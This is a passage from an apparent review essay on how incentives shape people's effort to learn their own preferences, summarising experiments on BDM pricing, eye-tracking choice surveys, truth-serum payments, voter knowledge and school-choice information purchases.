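A study that carries out one choice in 30 records almost entirely first impressions, and even a study that carries out half of the choices leaves many users uninformed.

### How demand changes when people learn

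Learning can make demand either more or less sensitive to price, depending on how users' first impressions are wrong. If all users resemble the one above, with true values split evenly between 1,200 and 3,600 diamonds, uninformed users all buy at 2,000 and all refuse at 2,800. Once informed, half of them buy at either price, so demand becomes less sensitive to price. But suppose the package is worth 2,400 to everyone, and half the users guess 1,200 and half guess 3,600. Before learning, half of them buy at either price. Once informed, they all buy at 2,000 and none buys at 2,800, so demand becomes more sensitive.

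Cao and Zhang assume in their model that guesses scatter around true values, so guesses vary more than the values do. Camara and colleagues' participants instead report an average of their possible values, which makes guesses vary less. A company that wants to know how widely its customers differ would therefore adjust the variation in its survey results down in the first case and up in the second, but it cannot tell from uninformed answers alone which case applies.

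Cao and Zhang found that choices in the game changed with the realization probability as their theory predicts. To forecast demand, they fitted the model to the 1,842 users who made a choice at a realization probability of 1/30 or 1/2. Its eight parameters describe how a user's valuation depends on her diamond balance and status in the game, how unsure she is of that valuation, and how burdensome effort is for her. They then set the probability to 1 and compared the predicted purchases with those of the 895 users whose purchase was certain to go through if they chose to buy. Cao describes the resulting estimates of actual demand as accurate in *Consumer inattention, uncertainty, and marketing strategy*, a 2018 dissertation that covers the same experiment.

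The forecast is a fair test, since the model never saw the choices it had to predict. However, it covers one product in one game, and the users who answered may not represent those who arrived. When the choice was hypothetical, 81 percent of users completed it, compared with 66 to 68 percent when the probability was 1/30, 1/2 or 1, perhaps because people with no interest in the package left when money was involved. Since completion rates were similar at those three probabilities, comparisons among them are safer than comparisons with hypothetical answers. A certain purchase also required more than thought, because a user without enough diamonds had to add to her account before she could buy.

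The forecast predicts what people do when a purchase is certain, which may differ from what they would do if they fully knew their values. In the example, a user facing a price of 3,200 learns her value only 40 percent of the time even when the purchase is certain. The fitted model includes an estimate of users' true values, so a company could also use it to calculate fully informed demand, but that calculation can't be checked against the experiment because no group in it was fully informed.

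### What people look at before they choose

Cao and Zhang inferred effort from purchases, while Yang, Toubia and de Jong measured it more directly, using cameras that track where people look on a screen. They studied choice experiments, in which people choose repeatedly among versions of a product so that a company can work out how much they value each feature. Many such experiments now carry out a choice with some probability to encourage honest answers. In *An Incentive-Aligned Mechanism for Conjoint Analysis*, Ding (2007) used packages built around the iPod music player and found that a survey with real consequences predicted purchases substantially better than a standard one. However, people can answer honestly without considering their options carefully.

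*Attention, Information Processing and Choice in Incentive-Aligned Choice Experiments* (Yang, Toubia and de Jong, 2018) reports three eye-tracking experiments that varied the realization probability, the chance that a participant's choice would be carried out, from 0 to 1. As it rose, people studied the relevant information more carefully and covered more of it. They also became more sensitive to price and less drawn to novelty. Starting a questionnaire with a high-probability question made people pay more attention to all the questions that followed, so a company that can afford only one such question should probably ask it first.

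People are most willing to choose something new when their choices are unlikely to be carried out. This finding matters most for a company with an unfamiliar product, because it will probably carry out few of the choices participants make in its survey, or none if the product does not exist yet. The survey could then overstate demand even if all participants answered honestly.

In a 2015 working paper on the same research, Yang, Toubia and de Jong compared probabilities of 0, 0.01, 0.50, 0.99 and 1 that a choice would count. They found that people whose choices were more likely to count tended to choose more familiar products. The increase in price sensitivity came from people who cared more about the product category. Learning could explain this, since someone who doesn't care about a product has little to gain by studying it.

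Yang and colleagues instead attribute the changes in choice to psychological distance. They argue that a choice that will probably never take effect seems remote, and that people judge remote events by their general appeal and pay less attention to practical matters such as price. If distance is the cause, people who had learned everything about a product would still choose differently when their choice was unlikely to count, so raising the realization probability would correct the survey but paying people to learn would not. The two explanations also imply different uses of the data, because Cao and Zhang's forecast attributes the whole effect of the realization probability to learning.

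Yang's earlier dissertation, *Attention and preference measurement* (2014), used the same five probabilities but found a U-shaped pattern, which fits less well with the idea that attention rises steadily with the stakes. People paid about as much attention to a hypothetical question as to one that was certain to count, and less to those in between, although their choices in those two cases differed. Cao and Zhang's formula implies no effort at a probability of 0. The published article's finding of a steady rise deserves more weight because it rests on three experiments, while the dissertation reports one. But the dissertation shows that people sometimes study a hypothetical question closely, perhaps because they find it interesting or want to be helpful, and that similar attention can accompany different choices.

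### Why BDM answers move with the price range

Many experiments have found that the prices a planner might draw in the BDM mechanism affect what participants report, though in theory they should not. Most economists who tried to explain this concluded that people must have context-dependent preferences, meaning that the mechanism itself briefly changes what they want. For example, a shopper who hears that the price of a blender could be anything up to $200 may start to feel that $80 is cheap and be willing to pay it at that moment, even if she would have refused an hour earlier. Her answer is then honest but useless for predicting what she will do in a shop.

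*On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism* offers a less damaging explanation, with experimental evidence for it. The range of prices affects how much participants gain by learning their value, which is Var(*v*)/(2*R*) when prices are drawn evenly. Participants facing different ranges then report different amounts because some have thought more about the product than others. Each still does best to report the value she currently expects, so the mechanism remains incentive compatible.

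Independent errors already cancel in the average, so a change in effort can explain a shift in the average answer only if many people begin with the same mistake, such as overrating a meal kit whose ingredients turn out to arrive stale. That is plausible for new products with attractive descriptions. But people can also correct independent errors without moving the average, so a planner who sees no change in it cannot conclude that nobody learned anything.

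### Cards with a known value

An experimenter can separate the two explanations by giving participants something whose value they already know. If their answers still change with the range, the cause cannot be effort to learn their own preferences.

In an experiment described in *BDM Design Elements Pre-Analysis Plan* (Horlick, Palma and Drichoutis, 2026), participants received a card that they could exchange for $3 and named the lowest price at which they would sell it back. The experimenters then drew an offer, and participants sold at that offer if it was at least as high as the price they had named. Since the card could be exchanged for $3, they should always have named $3.

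| Highest possible offer | Average price asked for the $3 card |
|---|---|
| $4 | $2.68 |
| $6 | $3.41 |
| $12 | $5.45 |

The plan does not state the $12 figure, but it follows from how Horlick and colleagues match the follow-up experiment to this one. The averages are close to the midpoints of the ranges ($2, $3 and $6), and Horlick and colleagues suspect that participants drift toward the middle of whatever scale they see. The researchers had expected the size of the shift to vary with people's attitudes to risk, but found no correlation.

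Horlick and colleagues scheduled a follow-up for three days in February 2026 with about 75 participants. It keeps the range at $0 to $12 but varies the card's value between $3, $6 and $9. If people drift toward the middle of the range, they should ask too much for the $3 card, about the right amount for the $6 card and too little for the $9 card. Participants first had to answer 11 questions about the rules correctly, though the researchers acknowledge that some might pass by trial and error. The researchers registered their predictions in advance, which prevents them from choosing a convenient test after seeing the data.

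These errors cost participants little. With offers spread evenly from $0 to $12, a participant who asks $5.45 for a $3 card loses about 25 cents on average (2.45²/24). Some economists have argued that people make such mistakes because they have little to lose. If this fully explained the mistakes, people should make worse ones when the experimenter is less likely to pay them.

Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman (2024), in *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation*, tested this with more than 3,800 online participants across three experiments. In the first, people again priced cards of known value using the BDM mechanism. The experiment varied whether payment covered every round or only one, and whether it was certain, a matter of chance or hypothetical. Neither affected how far prices strayed from the card's value. Wider ranges of possible prices led to larger errors, and people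 priced the more valuable cards more accurately. The second experiment replaced the BDM mechanism with an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The errors were smaller, but certainty of payment again made no difference. The third experiment concerned choices between gambles.

The results show that part of the price range's effect does not come from learning about the product. A planner who changes the range and sees different answers therefore cannot attribute the whole change to people studying harder. Some of the change may still come from effort when the product is unfamiliar, as *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism* proposes, because the results with known cards rule out effort only for cards.

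Varying the realization probability gives a cleaner test. It made no difference when people knew the value of what they were pricing, but it changed choices in the soccer game and the eye-tracking experiments, where people had something to learn. We would expect this pattern if learning takes effort. Drichoutis and colleagues suggest a similar reason for their own result, that pricing a card takes too little thought for extra effort to help. The comparison is still rough because the studies differ in many other ways, including whether people were buying or selling.

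However, Drichoutis and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by Ahles and others in which people whose answers had a 1 or 10 percent chance of counting gave valuations statistically indistinguishable from those of people whose answers were certain to count. All three groups gave lower valuations than people who answered hypothetically. This suggests that a small chance of counting may be enough for a planner who needs only the average valuation. The study is weaker evidence about learning, since the averages could be the same even if the groups differed greatly in how much they knew.

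### Who accepts a payment to take part

Planners can also pay people to choose an unfamiliar option. In theory, such a payment can either strengthen or weaken the motive to learn about the option first. *Attention and Selection Effects* (Ambuehl, Ockenfels and Stewart, 2018) studies who accepts such payments and how much they know when they do.

One laboratory experiment offered 584 participants €2, €6 or €10 to take a gamble that was equally likely to lose them €12 or nothing. Participants knew the payment but not whether they would lose. To find out, they could check a list of 60 completed sums, such as 23 + 45 = 68, for as long as they liked. If the gamble was safe, 35 of the sums were right and 25 were wrong; otherwise the numbers were reversed. Finding one correct sum raised the chance that the gamble was safe only from 50 to 58 percent, so participants had to check many to be fairly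 sure.

| Payment | Result if safe | Result if not | Best choice without checking | Worth of knowing for certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €2 | +€2 | −€10 | Refuse | €1 |
| €6 | +€6 | −€6 | Either | €3 |
| €10 | +€10 | −€2 | Accept | €1 |

Ambuehl and colleagues use a standard model of costly attention in which a person can seek any kind of information, and the effort required is proportional to how much uncertainty the information removes. The model measures uncertainty by entropy, so a fair coin toss has about 0.69 units. Suppose one participant finds sums easy and would give up €1 to avoid the effort of removing one unit of uncertainty, while another finds them hard and would give up €4. The model predicts that the first accepts the gamble 42 percent of the time for €2 and 58 percent of the time for €10. The second never accepts for €2 and always accepts for €10, without checking anything.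 At the higher payment, the gamble turns out badly half the times the second participant accepts it, but only 14 percent of the times the first does.

A higher payment should therefore draw in people who find it hard to learn about the gamble, and they should know less about it when they accept. The experiment confirmed both predictions. Participation responded more strongly to the payment when the lists of sums were longer and so took more time to check. As the payment rose, the people who accepted had weaker backgrounds in mathematics, scored lower on average on a reasoning test, and wanted more money to check sums.

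People who are good at sums might also feel differently about risk, which could produce the same pattern even if learning played no role. To rule this out, Ambuehl and colleagues ran a control treatment in which participants saw only the first 20 sums and a computer told them how many were right. Everyone now had the same information without effort, and the differences between those who accepted and refused disappeared.

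A company that pays people to try its product and treats those who accept as typical customers may run into the same problem. A larger payment attracts more people, but it also shifts the mix toward those who know least about what they have agreed to. The laboratory gamble has an answer that anyone can find by checking enough sums, whereas a shopper deciding whether to buy a year of meal kits has no such answer to find. The gamble also gives people a reason to learn only about a possible loss, so it cannot show whether payments make them overlook a product's benefits.

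### Paying for surprisingly common answers

The experiments closest to forecast payments use the Bayesian truth serum, which scores an answer by how much more common it is than people predicted. Weaver and Prelec tested whether these scores make people more careful and honest. In their first experiment, 133 people on two university campuses saw 72 names and terms from areas such as philosophy and electronics. They said which they recognized and estimated how many others would recognize each one. The experimenters had secretly invented 24 of the items, so anyone who claimed to recognize one of those was either careless or untruthful.

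The experimenters told some participants that the top third by truth-serum score would earn $25 each. They told the others that a randomly chosen third would earn $25 each, and asked them to answer honestly. Within each group, some people also received 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognize, which gave them a reason to exaggerate.

People whose bonus depended on their scores claimed to recognize fewer invented items than the control group, whether or not they also earned 10 cents per item. They recognized about as many real items as the control group, so they had not simply become more reluctant to say yes. The scores made the most difference when people also had a reason to exaggerate. An overclaimer could earn at most $2.40 from the invented items, which is small next to a $25 bonus, and a larger payment per item might have had more effect.

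The scores may have worked partly because people believed in them. The experimenters told participants that the method rewards honesty, that an MIT professor had invented it and that the journal *Science* had published it. In a later experiment, Weaver and Prelec paid people by their scores without any explanation, and participants became less likely to claim to recognize invented items as the survey went on, seemingly because they learned from the payments. Truth-serum payments worked better than asking people to sign an oath to be truthful, and they removed the usual bias from a survey about contributing to a public good.

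The experiment only partly tests forecast payments. The bonus depended on the scores of people's answers, whereas BDM-with-betting would reward accurate estimates about others. Participants also answered 72 short items, which gave them many chances to notice which answers paid, while someone answering a survey about one new product would have only one.

### Making the product easier to learn about

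A planner who cannot raise the reward for learning can try to make learning easier. In Cao and Zhang's formula, effort depends on the ratio *r*/*c*, so making a product 30 times easier to learn about increases effort as much as raising the chance that a purchase is carried out from one in 30 to certainty. Virtual reality is one way to do this for a product that does not exist yet. With only a three-dimensional model, a company can let people walk around a virtual shop, pick the product up and look at it from every side.

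Harz, Hohenberg and Homburg (2022), in *Virtual Reality in New Product Development*, studied 631 potential buyers of two durable products that companies were about to launch. Software recorded what people examined, how long they spent and what they bought in a simulated shop. Harz and colleagues used these data to forecast monthly sales with a model that follows buyers from first hearing of a product, to looking into it, to buying it. After the launch, they compared the forecasts with a year of sales data from the market research company GfK.

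| | Error in first-year sales | Average error in monthly sales |
|---|---|---|
| First product | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| Second product, original forecast | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Second product, with actual advertising spending | 0.0% | 26.5% |

The last row uses information that nobody had before launch. Harz and colleagues report an average monthly error of 23 percent across both products, which matches the average of the first and last rows. With the forecast the second company would have had at the time, the average is about 32 percent. That is still good for a field where, by the estimates they cite, 40 to 90 percent of new durables fail. Their approach improved monthly accuracy by more than 30 percent over the strongest alternative model, and they attribute a substantial part of that gain to virtual reality.

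To find out why it helped, they randomly assigned 210 people to virtual reality with a headset, virtual reality on an ordinary computer screen, or a studio with real products on a shelf. In both kinds of virtual reality, what people looked at, said they preferred and bought were more consistent with each other than in the studio. People also felt more present and found the situation more vivid, but the simulation did not make them feel less uncertain about their decisions. They may therefore not have learned more about what the product was worth to them. They may instead have behaved more as they would in a shop, which would improve a sales forecast just as well.

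Sales figures include both buyers who are happy with their purchase and buyers who regret it, so an accurate forecast of first-year sales is not evidence that the previews revealed how much informed buyers would value the product. A simulated shop can show a buyer how a product looks and works, but not whether she will keep using it. The families in Ghana could hardly judge that even after tasting water from a real filter.

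## Experiments and surveys with voters and school applicants

Voters can't examine a policy the way shoppers examine a product in a simulated shop, so researchers have mostly asked them factual questions about politics and compared the answers with their votes. These surveys measure how much voters know, but researchers need experiments to find out what would make voters learn more.

### How much voters know

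In *What Americans Know about Politics and Why It Matters* (1996), the political scientists Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter collected questions that pollsters had asked over about half a century. Many people could not answer basic ones. Men, white people, older people and those with more money or education tended to know more.

In *Is Journalistic Truth Dead?* (2024), Charles Angelucci and Andrea Prat tested about 15,000 Americans' knowledge of current news in 11 monthly surveys by asking them to tell a true news story from a fake one. Forty-seven percent confidently chose the true story, 3 percent confidently chose the fake one, and the rest were unsure. Social and economic differences between people mattered more than party differences.

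Prior and Lupia (2008), in *Money, Time, and Political Knowledge*, asked a representative sample of Americans 14 questions shortly before the 2004 presidential election. Most were about the campaign, such as the candidates' positions on tax cuts or the share of Americans without health insurance. Under ordinary survey conditions, people answered 4.5 questions correctly on average. Those who followed politics most of the time averaged 6.2, and those who rarely did averaged 3.5.

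*Uninformed Votes* (Larry Bartels, 1996) estimates how much voters' lack of information mattered in six presidential elections. It compares people with similar backgrounds whom interviewers had rated as better or worse informed, and uses the differences to predict how everyone would have voted with full information. An individual's chance of voting for a given candidate changed by about 10 percentage points on average. Many of these changes canceled out across the electorate, but voters' errors were partly shared, so sitting presidents did almost 5 points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats almost 2 points better.

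### Why comparing voters is not enough

Suppose half of a city's citizens own their homes. Among owners, 80 percent read the waterworks measure and 70 percent support it. Among renters, 20 percent read it and 30 percent support it. Reading changes nobody's mind. Because 80 percent of the people who read the measure are owners, support among readers is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62 percent. Among those who didn't read it, support is 38 percent. A researcher comparing the two groups would conclude that reading raises support by 24 points.

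He could avoid this mistake by comparing owners with owners and renters with renters, as Bartels did with people's backgrounds. But this works only for differences that the survey recorded.

Informed people vote more often, but Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2005), in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, point out that people may seek information because they have already decided to vote. They describe David Lassen's study of a Copenhagen referendum, before which residents of four of the city's 15 districts received detailed information about the choices. Those residents were more likely to vote, which suggests that information can also raise turnout.

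Anthony Fowler and Michele Margolis gave people political information in *The Political Consequences of Uninformed Voters* (2014), and the uninformed recipients moved toward the Democrats. Bartels's estimates, by contrast, imply that fuller information would have reduced the Democratic vote. The two studies cover different years and kinds of information, so both could be right. But a planner can't safely use either one to predict how informed citizens would vote on a particular measure.

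### Paying for correct answers

Prior and Lupia also tested whether people would know more if they had a reason to try. Of the 1,550 people they invited, 1,220 completed the survey. The researchers offered a randomly chosen half $1 for each correct answer. Independently, they gave half the sample one minute per question and the other half 24 hours for all 14, which allowed people to look things up.

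| Average number of correct answers out of 14 | One minute each | One minute each, $1 per answer | 24 hours | 24 hours, $1 per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Follow politics most of the time | 6.2 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Follow politics some of the time | 3.9 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| Rarely follow politics | 3.5 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Aged 60 or older | 4.6 | 5.1 | 6.3 | 5.9 |

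The payment raised the average score by 11 percent when people had a minute, extra time raised it by 18 percent, and the two together raised it by 24 percent. Prior and Lupia conclude that ordinary surveys understate what people know, because some respondents don't bother to search their memory. The payment helped moderately interested people most. It didn't help people who rarely follow politics, probably because they had little to remember, unless they also had time to look things up.

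Paying everyone for correct answers is an expensive way to get a little more effort. Prior and Lupia paid people in the one-minute groups an average of $5.00 each, and this added an average of half a correct answer per person. Most of the money went to answers people would have given anyway. In the 24-hour groups, payment added only 0.2 correct answers per person.

Payments also change answers people give out of party loyalty. Republicans, for example, tend to overestimate inflation under a Democratic president. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Political Ignorance and Partisan Bias Go Down When Survey Respondents Are Rewarded*, Bullock, Gerber, Hill and Huber found that rewards for correct answers greatly reduced both ignorance and partisan bias. Some of what looks like ignorance in surveys may therefore be party loyalty.

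All of these questions have answers that the researchers can check, unlike the question of whether the waterworks measure would suit a particular citizen.

### Paying people to vote

An incentive to vote might get people to learn without anyone checking what they know. Shineman (2016), in *If You Mobilize Them, They Will Become Informed*, tested this in the 2011 San Francisco city election, which included races for mayor, sheriff and district attorney and eight ballot measures. She gave some participants a prepaid $25 card and told them she would activate it after the election but cancel it if official records showed they hadn't voted. They also received a registration form, voting instructions and two email reminders. Nobody was paid extra for learning about the candidates or measures.

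*Incentivizing participation would increase voter turnout and political information* (Shineman 2012) reports that turnout rose from 44.6 percent to over 80 percent in a summary covering all 349 participants. The main comparison, of about 180 people, also showed gains in knowledge. The table gives the effects on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Effect of mobilization | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
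| Placing candidates correctly from left to right | +7.7 | 3.7 |
| Knowing the mayoral candidates' parties | +8.4 | 2.7 |
| Knowing how many candidates a voter can rank | +12.0 | 6.3 |
| Having a preference on the ballot measures | +8.7 | 5.6 |
| Feeling informed about the ballot measures | +6.3 | 3.3 |
| Political engagement outside the election | −1.9 | 1.8 |

The gain in knowledge of the ranking rule is weak evidence of learning, because the voting instructions explained how to fill in a ranked ballot. The instructions didn't describe the candidates or the measures, so participants must have learned about those on their own. Most of the estimates are imprecise, and the participants were not a random sample of the city, because Shineman recruited them through college classes and job advertisements.

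When she also gave people a 42-page packet from the official voter guide and links to candidates' videos, the gains were mostly larger. Their placement of candidates improved by 13.0 points, and their tendency to have a preference on the measures rose by 14.9 points. Those preferences were not necessarily informed, though, and the study could not show whether participants voted as they would have with full information.

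Pivotal-voting theory doesn't explain these gains well. In that theory, information is worth nothing to a citizen who stays home and very little to one who votes in a city-wide election, because a single vote is unlikely to change the result. According to *Signaling Sophistication*, researchers know surprisingly little about why people become informed, but entertainment and civic duty are among the leading explanations. Duty could explain Shineman's result if people who expect to vote feel they ought to know what they are voting on.

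Getting everyone to vote could also reduce learning. In Rohde's theoretical model, a fine high enough to make everyone vote increases the number of people who acquire information only if voting is burdensome. If voting is easy, fewer people acquire information than when voting is voluntary.

Shineman could run her experiment only because California allows payments for turning out in local elections. Such payments are illegal in all federal elections and in 48 states.

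### What uninformed voters do

People who vote without learning may cancel out the votes of those who have learned. In 1994, almost a million people who voted for governor of Illinois skipped a constitutional amendment on the same ballot, although the amendment was listed first. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed that such abstentions reflect a "swing voter's curse", in which a voter who knows little may prefer to leave the decision to people who know more.

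Battaglini and colleagues tested this idea in a laboratory experiment, which Houser, Morton and Stratman describe. The experimenters choose one of two jars at random. One contains three red and nine white balls, and the other three yellow and nine white. Each participant sees one ball from the chosen jar. A red or yellow ball reveals which jar it is, and a white ball reveals nothing. Participants then vote for a jar or abstain, and everyone benefits if the majority is right.

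Suppose there are seven voters, both jars are equally likely, and the other uninformed voters abstain. An uninformed voter who guesses can hurt the group when exactly one of the other six knows the jar, which happens 36 percent of the time. Half of those times she guesses wrong and creates a tie, which a coin toss decides. Guessing therefore lowers the group's chance of being right by 0.36 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 9 percentage points. The group is right 93 percent of the time if all uninformed voters abstain and 76 percent of the time if they all guess.

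The prediction changes when some voters are partisans who always favor the same jar. Uninformed voters should then sometimes vote for the other jar to offset them, even if they think it is less likely to be the right one. In 240 elections, uninformed participants behaved much as the theory predicts, tending to abstain when there were no partisans and to vote for the other jar when there were. The published version of *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2010) reports that they did not fully offset the partisans and that some individuals behaved differently.

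This result supports the concern that led Camara and colleagues to add forecast payments to a committee vote. Some real voters act on what would be true if their vote decided the outcome, instead of simply voting for the option they think is better. In the jar experiments this behavior helps the group, because all the voters except the partisans want the same thing.

### Elections in which information has a price

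In those experiments, voters received information for free. Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim (2016), in *Voting with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, charged participants for it and varied the group size, the price and the accuracy of the information.

Participants in the experiment bought more information than the theory predicts. Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute this to poor strategic thinking and to random mistakes, which participants make more often when mistakes reduce their payoff only slightly. But *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* (Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants in committee experiments by Elbittar and others and by Grosser and Seebauer consistently bought less information than predicted. The laboratory evidence therefore does not settle whether real committees would gather too much or too little information.

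People also abstain less when they have to acquire information themselves. Morton, Piovesan and Tyran (2019) note in *The dark side of the vote* that such people typically vote even if they remain uninformed. In the jar experiments, everyone knew how likely the others were to be informed, but when information has a price, a voter who hasn't bought any has to guess whether the others have.

*Individual and Collective Information Acquisition* compares people who decide in advance how much information to collect with people who collect it step by step and stop when they are satisfied. Those who decided in advance collected too much. Collecting step by step left people better off overall, particularly when groups had to decide unanimously. This fits the theoretical case for asking committee members one at a time. However, groups that collected step by step under majority rule made especially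 hasty and inaccurate decisions.

### What a promise of free information does

Aycinena and colleagues show that people who already lean one way can read more on their own when they expect to receive neutral information. For example, a city's plan to mail every voter a neutral guide could lead such voters to read more beforehand instead of waiting for it.

Each participant had to guess whether a jar was red or blue, with both equally likely. A red jar held 60 red balls and 40 blue ones, and a blue jar held the reverse. Participants received four free draws and could buy up to five more at a price that varied from 0 to 100 points per ball. A correct guess earned 1,000 points and a wrong one 300. Depending on the treatment, participants saw all four free balls before deciding how many to buy, two before and two after, or all four after.

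A participant who has seen three red balls and one blue, with no free balls left, has a 69 percent chance of being right if she guesses that the jar is red. If she buys one or two more balls, red will still be ahead or tied whatever she draws, so she will have no reason to change her guess. She should therefore buy several balls or none. If she cares only about her average earnings, she should buy only if each ball costs less than about 6 points.

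Another participant has seen two red balls and knows that she will see two more free balls later. She also puts the probability of a red jar at 69 percent. But there is a 22 percent chance that the last two balls will both be blue, which would leave her undecided. In that case, one purchased ball would raise her chance of guessing correctly from 50 to 60 percent, which is worth 70 points. Buying a ball now is therefore worth about 16 points to her, and she should buy one at any price below that.

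If what she has seen leaves her exactly undecided, the promise of more free balls instead lowers the value of one ball to her. That ball is worth 70 points if no more free balls are coming, 34 if two are, and 24 if four are.

The experiment had 156 participants in Guatemala and the United States, and the results mostly followed these predictions. Among people who leaned one way, 53.5 percent bought at least one ball when they expected two more free balls, compared with 34.5 percent when they expected none. Among the 84 people who faced all the treatments, the figures were 40.8 and 31.3 percent. Undecided people bought less when they expected free balls. In all these cases, people bought information far more often than they should have.

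Among people who leaned one way, the additional purchases did not make guesses more accurate. The theory also predicts this, since a promise of free information encourages small purchases but removes the need for large ones. Aycinena and colleagues suggest that expecting a jury discussion might encourage jurors to inform themselves in the same way. However, their participants decided alone and received the whole reward for being right, whereas a voter receives almost none of the benefit of her learning.

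### Learning from other voters

Discussion helps only if voters share good information. In a laboratory election in *Social Media, Misinformation, and Voting* (Mukherjee and Rentschler, 2021), participants could buy information and share it through a social network. The network significantly improved group decisions when participants could share only the truth.

Even honest opinions can mislead if most people share a mistake. Morton and colleagues studied groups of five that voted on questions with a right answer, including some that most people get wrong. A second group voted after hearing how many members of an earlier group had chosen each option. If everyone's judgment is equally reliable, a member should give each earlier vote the same weight as her own first impression, and so change her mind if the other option won by more than one vote.

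This improved the second group's decisions when most people's judgment was right and made them worse when it was wrong. Morton and colleagues also tried telling groups how often earlier groups had been right, without saying which option they had chosen. In theory, a voter who hears that most earlier groups got a question wrong should vote against her own first impression. Participants did not do so often enough for this information to help.

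On a committee with forecast payments, a common misconception could survive in the same way as the false rumor about the meal kits.

### What students pay to know about schools and rivals

School choice allows a direct test of whether a mechanism leads people to study their rivals instead of their own options. Families often have a lot to learn about their options. New York City's high school directory, for example, is 600 pages long and covers nearly 700 programs, and a student can rank up to 12 of them.

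*Information Acquisition and Provision in School Choice* (Chen and He, 2020) compares two common ways of assigning students to schools. Under immediate acceptance, schools fill their seats with students who ranked them first before considering those who ranked them second. A student who ranks a popular school first and is rejected may find her second choice full, so she can sometimes do better by ranking a less popular school first. Under deferred acceptance, schools accept students provisionally and can replace them as others apply, so a student never does worse by ranking schools in her true order of preference.

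In the experiment, three students competed for three schools with one seat each, and a lottery decided who had priority. School A was worth 100 points to everyone and school C was worth nothing. School B had a one-in-five chance of being worth 110 points to a student, and was otherwise worth 10. A hundred points were worth $1. Some participants could learn what B was worth to them. Others already knew this and could learn what B was worth to their two rivals. Both groups bid for the information under the BDM mechanism, with prices drawn between 0 and 15 points.

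Under immediate acceptance, a student who learns that B is worth 110 to her can rank it first. If the other two students don't know their own values, they both rank A first and she is sure to get B. She then earns 110 points instead of an average of 70. She has a one in five chance of this 40-point gain, so the information is worth 8 points on average. If the others are informed too, they may also rank B first, which reduces the value of the information to 5.2 points.

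Under deferred acceptance, the information helps her only if she comes first in the lottery and values B highly. She then chooses B over A and gains 10 points. The chance of this is one in 15, so the information is worth 0.67 points.

Information about rivals is worth much less. Under immediate acceptance, it changes a student's best ranking only if all three students value B highly, which happens less than 1 percent of the time. In that case, she should rank A first and let the other two compete for B. Under deferred acceptance, it should never change her ranking.

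| Average bids, in points | Worth in theory | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| Own value, immediate acceptance | 5.2 to 8 | 6.56 |
| Own value, deferred acceptance | 0.67 | 4.44 |
| Rivals' values, immediate acceptance | 0 to 0.24 | 4.51 |
| Rivals' values, deferred acceptance | 0 | 2.21 |

As theory predicts, participants bid more for both kinds of information under mechanisms where strategic ranking could benefit them. They also bid more for information about themselves than about rivals. But they bid far more than the information was worth, except for information about a student's own value under immediate acceptance. They paid to learn about rivals even under the mechanism that gives students no reason to do so.

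These mistakes cost participants very little. Someone who bids *w* points for worthless information loses an average of *w*²/30 points, so a bid of 4.51 points loses less than one cent on average. Bids may also have drifted toward the middle of the price range, as they did in the BDM experiments with cards of known value. This would inflate bids for nearly worthless information under both mechanisms, but would not explain why bids were higher under immediate acceptance.

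Chen and He propose other reasons for the high bids. They measured curiosity by letting participants pay to learn the outcome of a lottery they could no longer influence, and curiosity accounted for 21 to 32 percent of the average bid. Participants also bid more when they expected their rivals to bid more, which accounted for 51 to 71 percent. In theory, they should bid less under immediate acceptance, because information about one's own value is worth less when rivals have it too. Chen and He call this tendency conformity but do not claim to know its cause. People may feel they need to keep up with informed rivals, or they may assume that others are like them.

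### What free information adds

When Chen and He told all students their own values for free, average earnings rose by 8.16 points under immediate acceptance and 4.26 under deferred acceptance. The share of rounds in which school B went to a student who valued it highly, if there was one, rose by 24 and 13 percentage points, respectively. The gains were much smaller when students had to buy the information. After subtracting what they paid, earnings rose by 2.29 points under immediate acceptance and did not change significantly under deferred acceptance.

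Deferred acceptance gives students little reason to learn about schools, even though learning is valuable to the group. Suppose one student learns that B is worth 110 to her and the other two know nothing. If she comes first in the lottery, she takes B and gains 10 points, and the next student gets A instead of B and gains 70 points on average. Before she learns anything, the information has an expected value of 5.33 points to the group, of which she gets 0.67. Under immediate acceptance, its expected value to the group is 10.67 points, of which she gets 8. Deferred acceptance encourages students to rank schools honestly but gives them less incentive to learn their own preferences, much as voters who report honestly may have little reason to read the measure.

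Free information about rivals had no significant effect on earnings under either mechanism, but it saved students from paying for it. It did not make rankings less honest either. Under deferred acceptance, about 91 percent of students ranked schools honestly without the information and 92 percent with it. Chen and He suggest that school districts could provide this information by publishing past applications or letting students revise their choices after seeing others', as Wake County in North Carolina does. They also warn that families may copy one another's mistakes.

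Free information particularly helps people who would not pay for any. In the experiment, 44 of 288 participants bid zero in every round, but when they received information for free, they used it as effectively as the other participants did. A planner who relied only on incentives would leave such people uninformed, and there would probably be more of them if the incentives were smaller.

### Payments for predictions

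Chen and He also paid participants to predict what others would do, which none of the voting experiments above did. Each participant guessed the average bid of her two rivals, and a closer guess gave her a better chance of winning 5 points. Chen and He used the guesses to measure beliefs, and participants made them at the same stage as their bids, so the payment gave them no reason to learn about the schools. Nobody appears to have published the experiment needed to test majority-rule-with-betting, which would have to pay voters for predicting the vote share, give them time to study first and vary the size of the payment.

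The experimenter would also have to measure what voters expect of one another. If people tend to invest more in information when they think others will, as Chen and He's participants did, their initial expectations could determine whether a committee reaches the informed or the uninformed equilibrium.
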